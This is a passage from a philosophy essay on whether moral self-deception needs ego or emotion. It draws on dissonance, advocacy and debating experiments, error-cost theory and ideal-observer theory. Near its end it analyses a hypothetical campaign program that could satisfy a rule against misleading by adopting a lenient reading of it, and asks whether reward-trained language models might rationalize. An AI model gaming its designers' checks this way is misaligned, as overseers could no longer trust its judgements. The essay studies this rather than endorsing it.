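Festinger described dissonance as unpleasant, so his theory might only replace one emotional motive with another. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether the feeling matters. They gave students a pill that contained no drug, supposedly for a study of memory. They told some students that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that they would notice nothing. The students then wrote an essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, a ban they opposed. Zanna and Cooper reminded some of them beforehand that they were free to refuse, and instructed the others to write it.

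Zanna and Cooper measured agreement with the ban on a 31-point scale.

| What students expected from the pill | Free to refuse | Instructed to write |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| No effect | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Relaxation | 13.4 | 4.7 |

Students who expected the pill to make them tense could blame it for their discomfort, and they did not come to favour the ban. Those who expected it to relax them changed their attitudes the most, presumably because they felt tense despite the pill and so thought their tension was especially strong. All the students who were free to refuse had written an essay they disagreed with, so the inconsistency was the same for all of them. It seems to have changed their attitudes only when they thought it caused their discomfort. In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves gave people real drugs but told them the pills were inert. A sedative reduced attitude change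 and a stimulant increased it.

The evidence from these experiments that the motive depends on a feeling is weaker than it looks. The experiments rely on the finding that people change their attitudes more when they freely choose to write the essay, and the largest test of that finding did not replicate it.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition and reported an implausibly large effect. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. An experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and told the other to begin. A third group freely wrote about other policies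 the university might look into. The students then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with raising the fees.

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse. But their average agreement was 2.60, compared with 2.66 for students who had followed instructions. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas earlier reviews of such experiments had put the effect at 0.5 or 0.8. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for the rise made people slightly more favourable to it (d = 0.26), whether or not they felt free to refuse.

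Vaidis and colleagues concluded that free choice, which many theorists had considered essential, does not reliably produce attitude change in this procedure. Replying to critics in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) added that much of the wider research on dissonance also used samples that were too small.

The result is particularly hard to explain on Aronson's view. If people change their attitudes to protect their self-image, those who had only followed instructions should have changed less, because they had an excuse. But writing three paragraphs about tuition fees may not threaten anybody's self-image, so his explanation could still hold for more serious conduct.

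Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the small effect of writing the essay may support Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is enough. Self-persuasion, which needs no motive, might equally explain the effect, since somebody who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two convincing. Students who argued for the fee rise did report more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other policies, which self-persuasion does not predict. But the discomfort may have accompanied the change in attitude without causing it. Among students who freely argued for the rise, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to it. The researchers are cautious about this result because they asked about feelings after attitudes, and students who had changed their minds might already have felt better.

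The replication did not include a pill, so it did not test Zanna and Cooper's explanation directly, but it makes their small experiment much weaker evidence that a feeling is needed. It also does not establish that inconsistency can motivate people without a feeling, because the students who changed their attitudes had feelings too.

### Piper on keeping the self together

The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Pseudorationality*, gives consistency a more basic role. She takes from Kant the idea that a person must be rational to some degree to be an agent at all. Piper argues that a person can experience something only by recognising it as an instance of some concept. The person must also conceive of everything she experiences at a given moment as mutually consistent, which Piper calls horizontal consistency. Vertical consistency requires her to accept what her concepts imply, so that if she recognises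 a thing as red she also recognises it as coloured. The most general of these concepts is that of an experience of one's own. A person who could not recognise an event as her own experience could not see herself as able to respond to it.

Piper imagines someone walking down a New York street who meets a large, grey, prickly, shapeless thing that moos. If he cannot fit it into any of his concepts, he will at first be unable to think or act. She calls the tendency to prevent such a breakdown "literal self-preservation", because it preserves the self as a single rational agent. She insists that it is a disposition, not a desire, because a desire has to belong to an agent, and without this disposition there would be no agent.

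Nobody can make consistent sense of everything that happens, so people settle for an imitation of consistency. Piper calls this pseudorationality, a term she takes from Kant, and describes three ways of achieving it. In denial, a person fails to register the troublesome fact. In dissociation, she registers it but treats it as alien and unimportant. In rationalization, she stretches or shrinks a concept until the fact seems to fit, exaggerating the features that suit the concept and ignoring the rest. Nora could do all three by forgetting her days off, dismissing the rule on private meals as something only accountants care about, and stretching "client" to cover an old friend who once asked what her firm sells.

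Ignoring an anomaly can be rational, since a scientist may be right to distrust one strange reading that contradicts a well-tested theory. To tell when it is irrational, Piper asks whether a disinterested person with the same background and abilities as the person ignoring it could recognise the anomaly. If so, the fault lies with the theory that the person ignoring it is defending. People defend a theory this way when they are personally invested in it, meaning they identify with it, take pleasure or security from it, and would feel anxious or deprived without it.

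Piper's example of a selfless investor is a woman in a cult who is humble, generous and devoted to others, and who denies or explains away whatever conflicts with the cult's teaching. An attack on the teaching makes her anxious but not resentful, because she doesn't take it as an insult. In *First-Person Anomaly*, a chapter of a later book, Piper adds that the woman may well have a view of herself, for example as someone devoted to the teaching, without being vain about it. Suppose the cult makes hungry children fast, and she persuades herself that their crying is a sign of spiritual progress. Her motive is loyalty to the teaching, and she wants nothing for herself.

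Piper nevertheless says that the woman is deluded, not self-deceived. She reserves "self-deception" for people who defend a theory because it supports a flattering view of themselves. She defends this with the example of someone who wrongly believes that their spouse is a good person. If the spouse is skilled at seeming virtuous, the believer may simply have been fooled. Piper finds it natural to speak of self-deception only if the believer is avoiding the thought that they have bad taste or are indifferent to evil. She doubts that self-deception occurs without such a motive, but says she is open to counterexamples.

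These two explanations leave out love. A man may overlook the evidence against his wife because he wants her to be good, regardless of how her faults would reflect on him. Helen is a counterexample of this kind, most clearly when she blames herself for Tom's theft. The cult member is another on the definition used here, which does not include vanity. Whether to call her deluded or self-deceived is then mostly a choice of words. In describing her, Piper already grants that someone can distort evidence in this way without vanity.

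### Whether unity counts as ego

Literal self-preservation concerns the self, but it involves ego only in a formal sense, in which the self is whatever unites a set of thoughts as the thoughts of one agent. It differs from concern for one's advantage, because a person must be a single agent before she can have an advantage to pursue. It also differs from concern for self-image, since the cult member has the disposition without the vanity.

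If this disposition counts as ego, and Piper is right that every agent has to keep its thoughts together, then every possible agent has ego and premise 3 is false. If "ego" keeps its ordinary meaning, premise 3 can still be true, but the disposition may be an exception to premise 2. An unfeeling agent with no interest in itself would still have to make its beliefs consistent, and it might do so by distorting some of them.

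Piper does not show that this would happen. She defines personal investment partly by feelings such as pleasure and anxiety, and this investment makes her dogmatists distort the evidence. People without a favoured theory have the same basic disposition but little reason to distort anything.

The demand for consistency also doesn't determine which belief an agent gives up. Nora could have made her beliefs consistent by admitting that she was cheating, and the cult member could do so by giving up the teaching. Something has to make one belief harder to give up than another. In Piper's examples it is an attachment people feel, but a belief could also be hard to give up without any feeling, because too many of the agent's other beliefs and plans depend on it.

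## Assigned goals and the cost of being wrong

A belief may be hard to give up simply because being wrong about it would have serious consequences. If that is enough to bias a person's reasoning, self-deception doesn't require vanity or anxiety. Any goal could motivate it, as long as one mistake would set the goal back more than the opposite mistake would.

Mele's explanation of self-deception relies heavily on this idea, which he took from psychologists who study how people test everyday hypotheses. In 1993 James Friedrich argued that people testing a hypothesis try mainly to avoid the mistakes that would hurt them most, and only secondarily to find the truth. In 1996 Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman proposed that people stop looking for evidence once they are confident enough to accept or reject the hypothesis. How confident they need to be depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept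 or wrongly reject it, and on how much effort it takes to keep looking.

### How costs set a threshold

Suppose someone has to accept or reject a claim p. Let A be the cost to her goals of accepting p if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting p if it is true. Being right costs her nothing. If she puts the probability of p at P, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of P × R. Accepting is cheaper when

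P > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she accepts whatever is more likely than not. If wrongly rejecting p would be much worse, she accepts it on weak evidence. She doesn't have to calculate the threshold, or even be aware that the stakes affect her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain gourmet chocolate and hopes that it does not come from exploited farmers. Let p be the claim that the chocolate is untainted by exploitation. If Josh wrongly rejects p, he gives up a pleasure that no other chocolate gives him, so suppose R is 9. If he wrongly accepts p, he loses very little himself, so suppose A is 1. He then accepts p whenever its probability is above 0.1.

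Now suppose Josh works for an organisation that promotes fair trade among chocolate producers. He loves the chocolate as much as before and has the same hope. But he thinks he has a duty to describe the producer's labour practices accurately, and he would lose credibility if his own favourite turned out to be tainted. With A at 9 and R at 1, he needs a probability above 0.9.

If the evidence makes it 0.3 probable that the chocolate is untainted, the first Josh believes that it is, though this is probably false. The campaigner does not believe it, and someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would agree with him. If the probability is 0.7, the campaigner departs from the evidence, because he still won't believe that his chocolate is untainted.

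The same rule covers beliefs that nobody wants. A woman who fears a fire wonders whether she left the stove on. If she wrongly believes she did, she wastes a trip home, but if she wrongly believes she didn't, she may lose her house. If losing the house would be 99 times as bad as the wasted trip, she will believe the stove is on at any probability above 0.01. Like Ruth's belief in her own guilt, this belief doesn't have to soothe the person who holds it.

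On moral questions, the two possible mistakes often matter unequally to the person judging because one of them harms other people. A is low for the first Josh because his being wrong would hurt the farmers rather than him. If he cared about them as much as he cares about his chocolate, A would rise and he would demand better evidence. But caring about other people doesn't always make a person more careful. Because Helen loved Tom, condemning him wrongly would have been terrible for her, so she needed far more evidence of his guilt than she would have for any other boy.

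Josh stands to lose pleasure and reputation, but A and R can measure damage to any goal. For Grace, they would measure damage to the campaign against the smelter.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

When one mistake would do more harm than another, it is often rational to take more care to avoid it. A doctor who sees a 10 per cent chance that a child has bacterial meningitis may start antibiotics at once, because waiting could kill the child and the drugs will probably do little harm. Nobody would call her self-deceived for following this rule, and if Josh is only doing the same, he isn't self-deceived either.

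But the doctor still thinks the child probably does not have meningitis. If the antibiotics were dangerous, she might wait for a test result, but her estimate would still be 10 per cent. Josh could likewise say that his chocolate is probably tainted and that he is going to keep eating it, which would be callous but not self-deceived. Self-deception begins when the consequences of being wrong change his estimate, but he believes it is based on the evidence. He comes to think the chocolate is very likely fine, and if a friend asks, he says he has looked into it.

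The consequences of being wrong can affect an estimate by changing when someone stops looking for evidence. Suppose the chocolate is tainted, and Josh can consult up to three independent sources, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time. He stops as soon as one reassures him. Each source has only a 30 per cent chance of misleading him, but his overall chance of being falsely reassured is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

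Stopping early does no harm if Josh counts everything he has read. After two damning reports and one reassuring one, he should still think the chocolate is probably tainted. He deceives himself if he treats the third report as the answer and disregards the first two. He may easily do this, because stopping after the third report made it feel like a conclusion.

An honest estimate should not change when only the consequences of a mistake change, so if it does, those consequences have influenced it.

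### Why people are not always biased

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised the selectivity problem. People have strong wishes about many things and still judge many of them without bias. If a wish is enough to bias belief, it is hard to see why it does so only sometimes. Bermúdez answers that self-deceivers intend to acquire the belief, and that people form such an intention only in some cases.

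Mele answers that the wish alone does not determine the bias. The two versions of Josh have the same wish but differ because their mistakes would have different consequences. Similarly, Talbott's driver with the soft brake pedal could die if he wrongly trusted his brakes, but would lose only a few minutes if he wrongly doubted them.

Bermúdez replied that people can meet these conditions and still not deceive themselves. A third Josh, for whom being wrong would be just as bad as for the first, might read one newspaper report and sadly change brands. Mele and Eric Funkhouser answer that so many things affect belief that no theory could explain every case completely. Others, such as Lauria and Preissmann, add emotion to the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Mele's approach also argue that Bermúdez faces the same problem, since he has to explain why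 people form the intention in some cases and not others, and why only some of these intentions succeed. Bermúdez has responded, but the exchange at least shows that every account has to explain selectivity, so selectivity gives no special reason to bring in an intention.

This exchange doesn't address a weakness of error-cost theory, which is that it is very easy to guess someone's costs from what she ended up believing. If the third Josh changes brands, a defender can say that he must have cared more about the farmers than he let on. The campaigner example avoids this problem because anyone can find out where Josh works before asking what he believes. Experimenters can do the same with groups by assigning goals at random and comparing people's beliefs, and they then need to predict only the average.

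### Advocates

In Babcock's lawsuit experiment, the participants' roles gave them a direct stake in the settlement. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, with 3,104 participants, that tested how small a stake is needed.

In the first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. The researchers told some participants that he had stolen the money. They told the others that he had donated it to a children's hospital and that hackers had altered the records. They then randomly assigned each participant to play his defence attorney or prosecutor in a computer game. Defence attorneys had to press the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" from under his photograph, and prosecutors had to remove the word "INNOCENT". The five best players on each side would receive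 $10.

Participants also read about other good things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change to a cashier, and bad things, such as stealing an unlocked bicycle. They rated how far each act reflected his "true self", the deepest part of his character. Defence attorneys gave the good acts an average of 7.17 and the bad acts 4.79, while prosecutors gave them 5.85 and 6.44. The role affected these ratings about twice as much as the information about whether he had stolen the money.

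The later experiments ruled out several simple explanations. To test whether people come to like someone because they behave in a friendly way towards him, the researchers set up an interrogation in which each role called for a manner at odds with its goal. Interrogators had to get Harrison jailed by winning his friendship and trust, while his attorney had to keep him silent by making him frightened and ashamed. The interrogators still judged him more harshly than the attorneys did. Reading the rules alone didn't explain the results either. People who learned the prosecutor's rules for a memory test, knowing they would never play, thought Harrison's good acts reflected his true self better than his bad ones did. Those who expected to play the prosecutor saw no such difference.

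The researchers also tried to make people want to be accurate. They warned some participants that their role might bias them, and told them they had to evaluate Harrison accurately to win. They recruited 200 lawyers to imagine representing either side in a lawsuit over trade secrets. They then recruited another 200, who could enter a lottery for $200 by correctly guessing whether the defendant had stolen the secrets. In the table, a positive number means people thought the man's good acts reflected his true self more than his bad ones did.

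| Participants | Assigned to his side | Assigned against him |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Warned about bias and told to be accurate | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Lawyers | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Lawyers with a $200 lottery for accuracy | +0.3 | −0.6 |

The two sides disagreed in every case, though the gap was smallest among the lawyers who could win money for accuracy through a lottery. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of lawyers took part in separate experiments. The lottery also rewarded accuracy about the theft, and no such reward is possible for judgments about a man's true self, because there is no answer to check them against.

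One of the experiments measured how people rewarded and punished another player in an election game. Participants expected to write an advertisement for or against the player, with $5 at stake. Before writing it, they did a task that the researchers described as unrelated. The player had admitted to some wrong answers in a quiz and lied about others, and participants could add or deduct up to five cents for each. Those who expected to support the player added an average of 4.27 cents for an honest answer and deducted 3.04 for a lie. Those who expected to oppose the player added 3.64 and deducted 4.18. Both groups had the same evidence of the player's honesty, and nobody had yet argued for either side.

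Participants might have been answering in character, as someone told to play a prosecutor might. The small sums of real money make this less likely but don't rule it out. Melnikoff (2020), in *Reporting Summary*, notes that the researchers excluded 16 per cent of respondents for failing attention checks, and that the results apply to Americans and may not hold in very different societies.

Reminding people to be neutral doesn't seem to help much. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned students to sides in a classroom exercise and asked them to predict the outcome. Their bias did not decrease when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

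### Debaters

The best evidence that an assigned goal changes private estimates comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied tournaments that randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. After learning their side, debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and do no research. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries just before they spoke, at four tournaments covering 19 motions.

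Debaters first estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if true. For a motion against free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This estimate excluded their own debate so that confidence in their own skill would not affect it. Accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

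Before the tournaments began, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, Schwardmann and colleagues found a gap of 7.2 percentage points, with debaters leaning towards the facts that suited their side. Confidence in the side's chances differed by 5.9 points. On two of the three measures, a debater's randomly assigned side made more difference than her political views.

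Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour changed little. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence widened to about 8, even though debaters counted more arguments for their opponents than before. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about their side's chances.

These effects are modest, at about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies. A gap of 7 points could come from debaters who moved only slightly, from 48 per cent to 52. The evidence is also better for factual beliefs than for moral attitudes. Charity donations showed no clear effect before the debate overall, although they did at the two tournaments held in person, where supervision was stricter. Moral self-deception could still be common, however, because people often excuse themselves by getting the facts wrong, as Clifford's shipowner did.

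The study of debaters also tests error-cost theory. A reward for accuracy adds the same loss to either mistake, so it should move the threshold back towards 0.5. If Josh stood to lose another 10 for any mistake, A would be 11 and R would be 19, and his threshold would rise from 0.1 to about 0.37. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no detectable effect on bias about facts, and its apparent effect on confidence was not statistically significant.

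This result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the scoring rule barely penalized small errors. A debater whose report was 3.5 points away from her honest best guess reduced her chance of the prize by about 0.12 percentage points. That is worth about six cents with a €50 prize and less than one cent with a €5 prize, and only a few of her answers counted for payment. A debater who badly wanted to win the tournament had no reason to notice such a small loss.

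### Whether ego or feeling is still at work

Debaters want to win, and winning brings them status. Melnikoff and Strohminger offered bonuses, or asked lawyers to write about what they would find personally fulfilling in the case. Someone who thinks ego is necessary can argue that people took on the goal because they expected money or pride from it, so ego was the motive.

That may explain why they pursued the goal, but not what they came to believe. Nobody in these experiments was judging their own conduct, so there was no guilt to escape. Participants' opinions of themselves did not depend on whether Harrison was a decent man, and they could have defended him well while thinking him a crook. The researchers told the second group of lawyers the study was about whether legal training helps people form accurate beliefs, so professional pride should have pushed them towards accuracy, but they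 still favoured the side they had been given.

A defender of the view that moral self-deception requires ego or emotion could still argue that participants were influenced by the pleasure of being on the right side, or by a slight unease at arguing for the wrong one. Neither study rules this out, because the researchers could not remove the participants' ordinary feelings. Paying the winnings to a stranger would have removed most of the self-interest, but a participant might still have wanted to feel that she had won.

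Another explanation doesn't involve ego or feeling. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, suggest that a role biases people through coherence construction. In this model, a person judging a case holds many connected beliefs about the witnesses, the motive and the verdict. Beliefs that fit together strengthen each other and weaken those that don't fit, until they form a consistent story. If a role gives one verdict a small advantage at the start, the evidence for it comes to look stronger and the evidence against it weaker. A prosecutor may be partly unaware that this has happened.

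Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side, which partly explained their bias. The debaters seem to have forgotten to allow for this uneven effort, much as Josh might forget that he stopped looking when he found a reassuring report.

One could object that this error is unmotivated. If a debater spends 15 minutes thinking of reasons for a motion, they will come to mind easily, and ordinary bias will then skew her estimate. But she looked for those reasons because she had a goal, as did Betty, the campaign worker whom Mele counts as self-deceived. Nelkin would probably disagree about the debater, who may have no desire to believe anything in particular. On the definition used here, the debater's goal is enough to make her self-deceived if her evidence doesn't support her estimate.

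### Believing one's own lies

The debaters were about to persuade other people. Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection might favour self-deception because it makes people better deceivers, and in 2011 he and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea into a full theory. A liar has to keep the truth in mind, suppress it and watch his own behaviour, and the strain may show in his voice or face. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids that strain. If the falsehood comes out, people will also punish him less for an honest mistake than for a lie. Grace, with her inflated asthma figure, is a natural example.

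The theory implies that people will bias their beliefs when they expect to have to persuade someone, and several experiments fit this. In a laboratory study of 688 participants by Schwardmann and colleagues, those who knew they would have to convince others that they had done well on an intelligence test became about 6 percentage points more confident that they had. The effect was much smaller in a similar study with written persuasion. At the debating tournaments, judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. This suggests that believing one's case helps, though these debaters may have known better arguments for it.

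One criticism of the theory is that people are poor at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in a 2006 review that people's judgments about whether someone was lying were correct about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If liars rarely get caught, they gain little by fooling themselves first. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that in most such studies strangers tell unimportant lies and listeners can't question them, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could question them for days.

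Another difficulty is that false beliefs are dangerous to the person who holds them. A man who exaggerates his strength to frighten a rival may benefit from the bluff, but if he comes to believe it, he may start a fight he could lose. Von Hippel and Trivers suggested that people may keep some unconscious access to the truth, but the evidence for this is disputed. Their suggestion would also bring back the idea of a divided mind, which most philosophers hoped to avoid.

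Much self-deception has no obvious audience either. Josh can eat his chocolate alone, and Ruth persuaded herself of something that would only get her into trouble. A tendency that evolved for one purpose may operate where it serves none, as a taste for sugar does in a world full of sweets. But if every private case counts as a misfire, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Van Leeuwen argued in 2007 that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind and has no function of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether self-deception is an adaptation or a by-product among the questions philosophers still dispute.

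The experiments on advocates don't settle this. Participants in the first one only had to press a space bar, so they had nobody to convince. They may have been biased because the courtroom game triggered a tendency that evolved for real arguments, or because any goal biases belief, even without persuasion.

Even if von Hippel and Trivers are wrong about the history, selection can work the way their theory describes. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets all the food, without any idea that the eggs contain rivals. Selection could likewise leave people with a tendency to believe convenient things because such beliefs helped their ancestors persuade others. Nora would then read the rule on private meals leniently for a reason that has nothing to do with her own plans. She need not want to be convincing, and she isn't thinking about how many descendants she will leave.

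Whether such a bias amounts to a motive depends on how it works. If everybody overrated their own honesty by the same amount, whatever they wanted, the tendency would be more like a constant error than a motive. The debaters' bias was different because its direction depended on the goal they had been given. A selection process could also produce a goal-dependent bias, and so might the training of a language model. The agent would have to represent its current goal, such as winning the debate, but not who benefits when its goals affect its beliefs. Someone who searched Nora's mind might find no wish to fool the accounts department, even if such a wish, or its success in other people long ago, explains why she reasons as she does.

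## Whether a judge without interests or feelings would be exempt

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth defined right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary judge who has no emotions and favours nobody. More recently, philosophers have proposed software with some of the same traits to advise people whose feelings and interests mislead them. If moral self-deception requires ego or emotion, neither the imaginary judge nor the software could fall into it.

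### Firth's ideal observer

On an ideal observer theory, an act is right if a certain ideal judge would approve of it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that the judge does not detect a rightness that was already there, because the approval is what makes the act right. Firth gave his observer six traits:

1. it is omniscient, meaning that it knows every fact that is not itself a moral fact;
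2. it is omnipercipient, meaning that it can picture and use all those facts at once;
3. it is disinterested;
4. it is dispassionate;
5. it is consistent;
6. it is otherwise like a normal human being.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Firth's description of a disinterested observer as "entirely lacking in particular interests" and a dispassionate one as "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all".

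An interest is particular if it depends on who or what its object is, and not just on what the object is like. Helen's wish for Tom to be innocent is particular, because she would not feel the same about another boy who was exactly like him. A wish that no innocent child be punished is general, and Firth's observer could have it. The observer could also share Grace's wish that children not get asthma, but not a wish that her campaign be the one to save them.

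An agent can therefore be disinterested and still have goals, as long as it can state them without names or words like "me" and "mine". Suppose a program's goal is for as few children as possible to get asthma, and it supports Grace's campaign because that campaign is the most effective. The program is disinterested if it would support any other campaign with the same prospects. But wrongly doubting the campaign's figures might still set back its goal more than wrongly trusting them, and that imbalance could bias its judgement even though it is disinterested.

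Firth's observer could not deceive itself, but mainly because of traits other than its lack of interests and feelings. It knows every non-moral fact, including its own reasons for reacting as it does, so it cannot stop looking for evidence too early or forget Nora's days off. It also cannot be wrong about morality, since its approval settles what is right. These traits would protect it even if it had feelings. A real judge who lacked interests and emotions but did not know everything would not have that protection.

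Critics of the theory have mostly had a different worry, doubting that anyone should trust the moral judgement of an observer with no emotional responses and no particular interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Richard Brandt and Margaret Urban Walker. Such an observer sounds indifferent to everybody. A defender can add compassion and practical wisdom to the observer's traits, but the definition becomes circular if those traits include good moral judgement.

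Kawall defends ideal observer theory by treating the observer as a standard that people need not try to imitate when they deliberate. They can find out what it would approve of by ordinary means, such as talking to others, who may notice biases they can't see in themselves. His own version of the observer is omniscient, unimpaired and virtuous, so someone can defend the theory without thinking that a judge is better for having no feelings.

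### The artificial moral advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would bring people closer to Firth's ideal. A user tells the advisor which moral principles she accepts. It then gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those principles. Someone who cares about animals could ask it for a restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms, information she would struggle to get from the menu.

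The advisor would give advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", whereas Firth's observer judges what is right for everyone. The advisor would not be omniscient, since its user's principles would determine which facts it collected. But Giubilini and Savulescu say it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

They define each of these traits more narrowly than the words suggest. The advisor would be consistent in that it would give the same advice whenever it had the same principles, facts and request. It would be disinterested in that it would not favour a person or thing just for being that particular one, "unless specifically instructed to do so". A user could tell it to put her own interests first, and they say this would not detract from its ideal character. It would be dispassionate because it would only gather, model and process information,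 which they think requires no emotion.

The bias they claim to remove is therefore the distortion that emotion and intuition cause in people. Fear, for example, makes an outcome seem more probable than it is. They argue that emotions roughly substitute for calculations people have no time to make, and draw attention to what matters morally. Software could do both jobs without the prejudice that comes with disgust or anger. They do not claim that it would always be right, and they concede that people still handle many complex situations better.

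Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) make a related proposal in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, could not review their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. The proposal is to train a program on people's judgements about which features of patients matter, and use it to predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that intense emotions will not mislead such a program, but claim only that it "could potentially reduce bias".

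Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the advisor depends on each user having a stable set of moral values to enter, whereas people's values shift with context, recent events and the way someone frames a choice. They argue that no one is ever free of bias and able to report her true values. They regard the flexibility of people's values as useful in human thinking, so they do not accept that the advisor would simply be correcting a fault.

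Nora could exploit this weakness without meaning to. Suppose she tells the advisor that employees should get back what they have given their firm, and enters her unpaid evenings but not her days off. The advisor calmly recommends that she claim the dinner. It has no motive and has reasoned correctly, but its recommendation makes her self-deception look respectable. An advisor that fetched her attendance records itself would find the days off she left out, but it would not notice that she might never have proposed the principle if she had nothing to claim.

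Giubilini and Savulescu answer a similar worry by saying that surprising advice would make users reconsider their principles or their intuitions. Their example is a utilitarian who is told that he should give half his income to charity and decides to give a third instead. This may be honest reflection, or he may be adjusting his principles to keep more of his money, which was Kant's complaint. Liu and colleagues point out that users can also ignore the advice or look for a second opinion.

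The programmers' choices can also lead to errors. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts build in basic limits, such as never advising anyone to steal. Liu and colleagues answer that any such list puts some principles ahead of others, and that the principles conflict. A ban on racial discrimination, for instance, might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. An advisor that inherits a mistaken rule will apply it without emotion or favouritism and still make errors, though unmotivated ones.

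### Three agents

Whether an agent without ego or emotion could have a motive of its own depends on its goals. If it has none, it is exempt because nothing can motivate it, but it is also barely an agent. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up Nora's expenses has no stake in the total, so it cannot deceive itself, though it will give a wrong total if she types in the wrong figures.

A second agent wants only to be accurate. Imagine a forecaster who gives a probability q that a claim is true, and loses (1 − q)² if it is true and q² if it is false. If her evidence makes the probability P, her expected loss is

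P(1 − q)² + (1 − P)q²

which is smallest when q = P. She does best by reporting exactly what the evidence supports, whichever way it points. This is an accuracy goal in Kunda's sense, and an agent with no other goal has no motive to favour a conclusion.

The exemption is easy to lose. Suppose the forecaster's penalty for underrating a true claim is nine times her penalty for overrating a false one. If P is the claim's probability on the evidence, her best report is 9P / (9P + 1 − P). For a claim that is 30 per cent likely, she should report about 79 per cent. She might still believe 30 per cent and adjust only her report, but if she came to believe the 79 per cent, the penalty would have biased her belief.

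Wanting as many true beliefs as possible is also different from wanting the right answer to each question. The philosopher Richard Fumerton imagined an atheist scientist who can get a research grant only by coming to believe in God. The grant would let her discover many truths, so her love of truth gives her a reason to acquire a belief that her evidence does not support. To be exempt, an agent has to want the right answer to each question, even when a wrong answer to one would help it answer many others correctly.

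The third agent has some other goal but no ego or emotions. Suppose a program runs Grace's campaign. Its designers have told it to collect as many signatures as it can, and never to publish anything it judges to be misleading. It does not care who gets the credit or whether it will still be running next week. It knows what the health survey found, and that a leaflet with Grace's inflated figure collects far more signatures. Its instructions allow it to print that leaflet if it judges the figure to be a fair estimate.

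The rule against misleading the public makes it useful for the program to conclude that its action is morally acceptable. Without the rule, the program would need no such excuse, just as a person who did not care about being honest would need none.

Still, the program will not necessarily deceive itself. Its designers could keep its estimates separate from its goals, and it would often do better that way. Suppose wrongly rejecting a claim carries a loss of 9 and wrongly accepting it a loss of 1, so that the program should accept the claim if it is more than 10 per cent likely to be true. The evidence makes it 5 per cent likely, so accepting it has an expected loss of 0.95 and rejecting it 0.45. If the stakes, which already set the threshold, also push the program's estimate up to 15 per cent, they are counted twice, and the program will accept the claim and do worse by its own measure.

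That protects its beliefs about facts better than its reading of the rule. A wrong estimate of how many people will sign harms the campaign, but a lenient view of what counts as misleading helps it. The designers made publication depend on the program's own verdict, so the program can satisfy the rule by changing the verdict. If its goal had been to keep the public from actually being misled, leniency would have defeated it.

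The argument for immunity is therefore right about the agent with no goals and the agent that wants only the correct answer, since neither has a motive to favour any conclusion. Whether it is right about the program depends entirely on premise 2, which says that only ego or emotion can motivate self-deception. The experiments on advocates and debaters count against that premise, though all the participants had feelings. A program whose design gave it a motive to favour a conclusion, without ego or emotion, would be a clear counterexample if it existed and had beliefs.

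### Whether language models have beliefs

A language model trained only to predict text resembles the agent that wants accuracy only superficially, because it is accurate about which words come next and will predict a swindler's excuses as readily as an honest answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether later training on rewards makes it more like the campaign program and leads it to rationalize. Even if it does, the model would also need beliefs to count as self-deceived.

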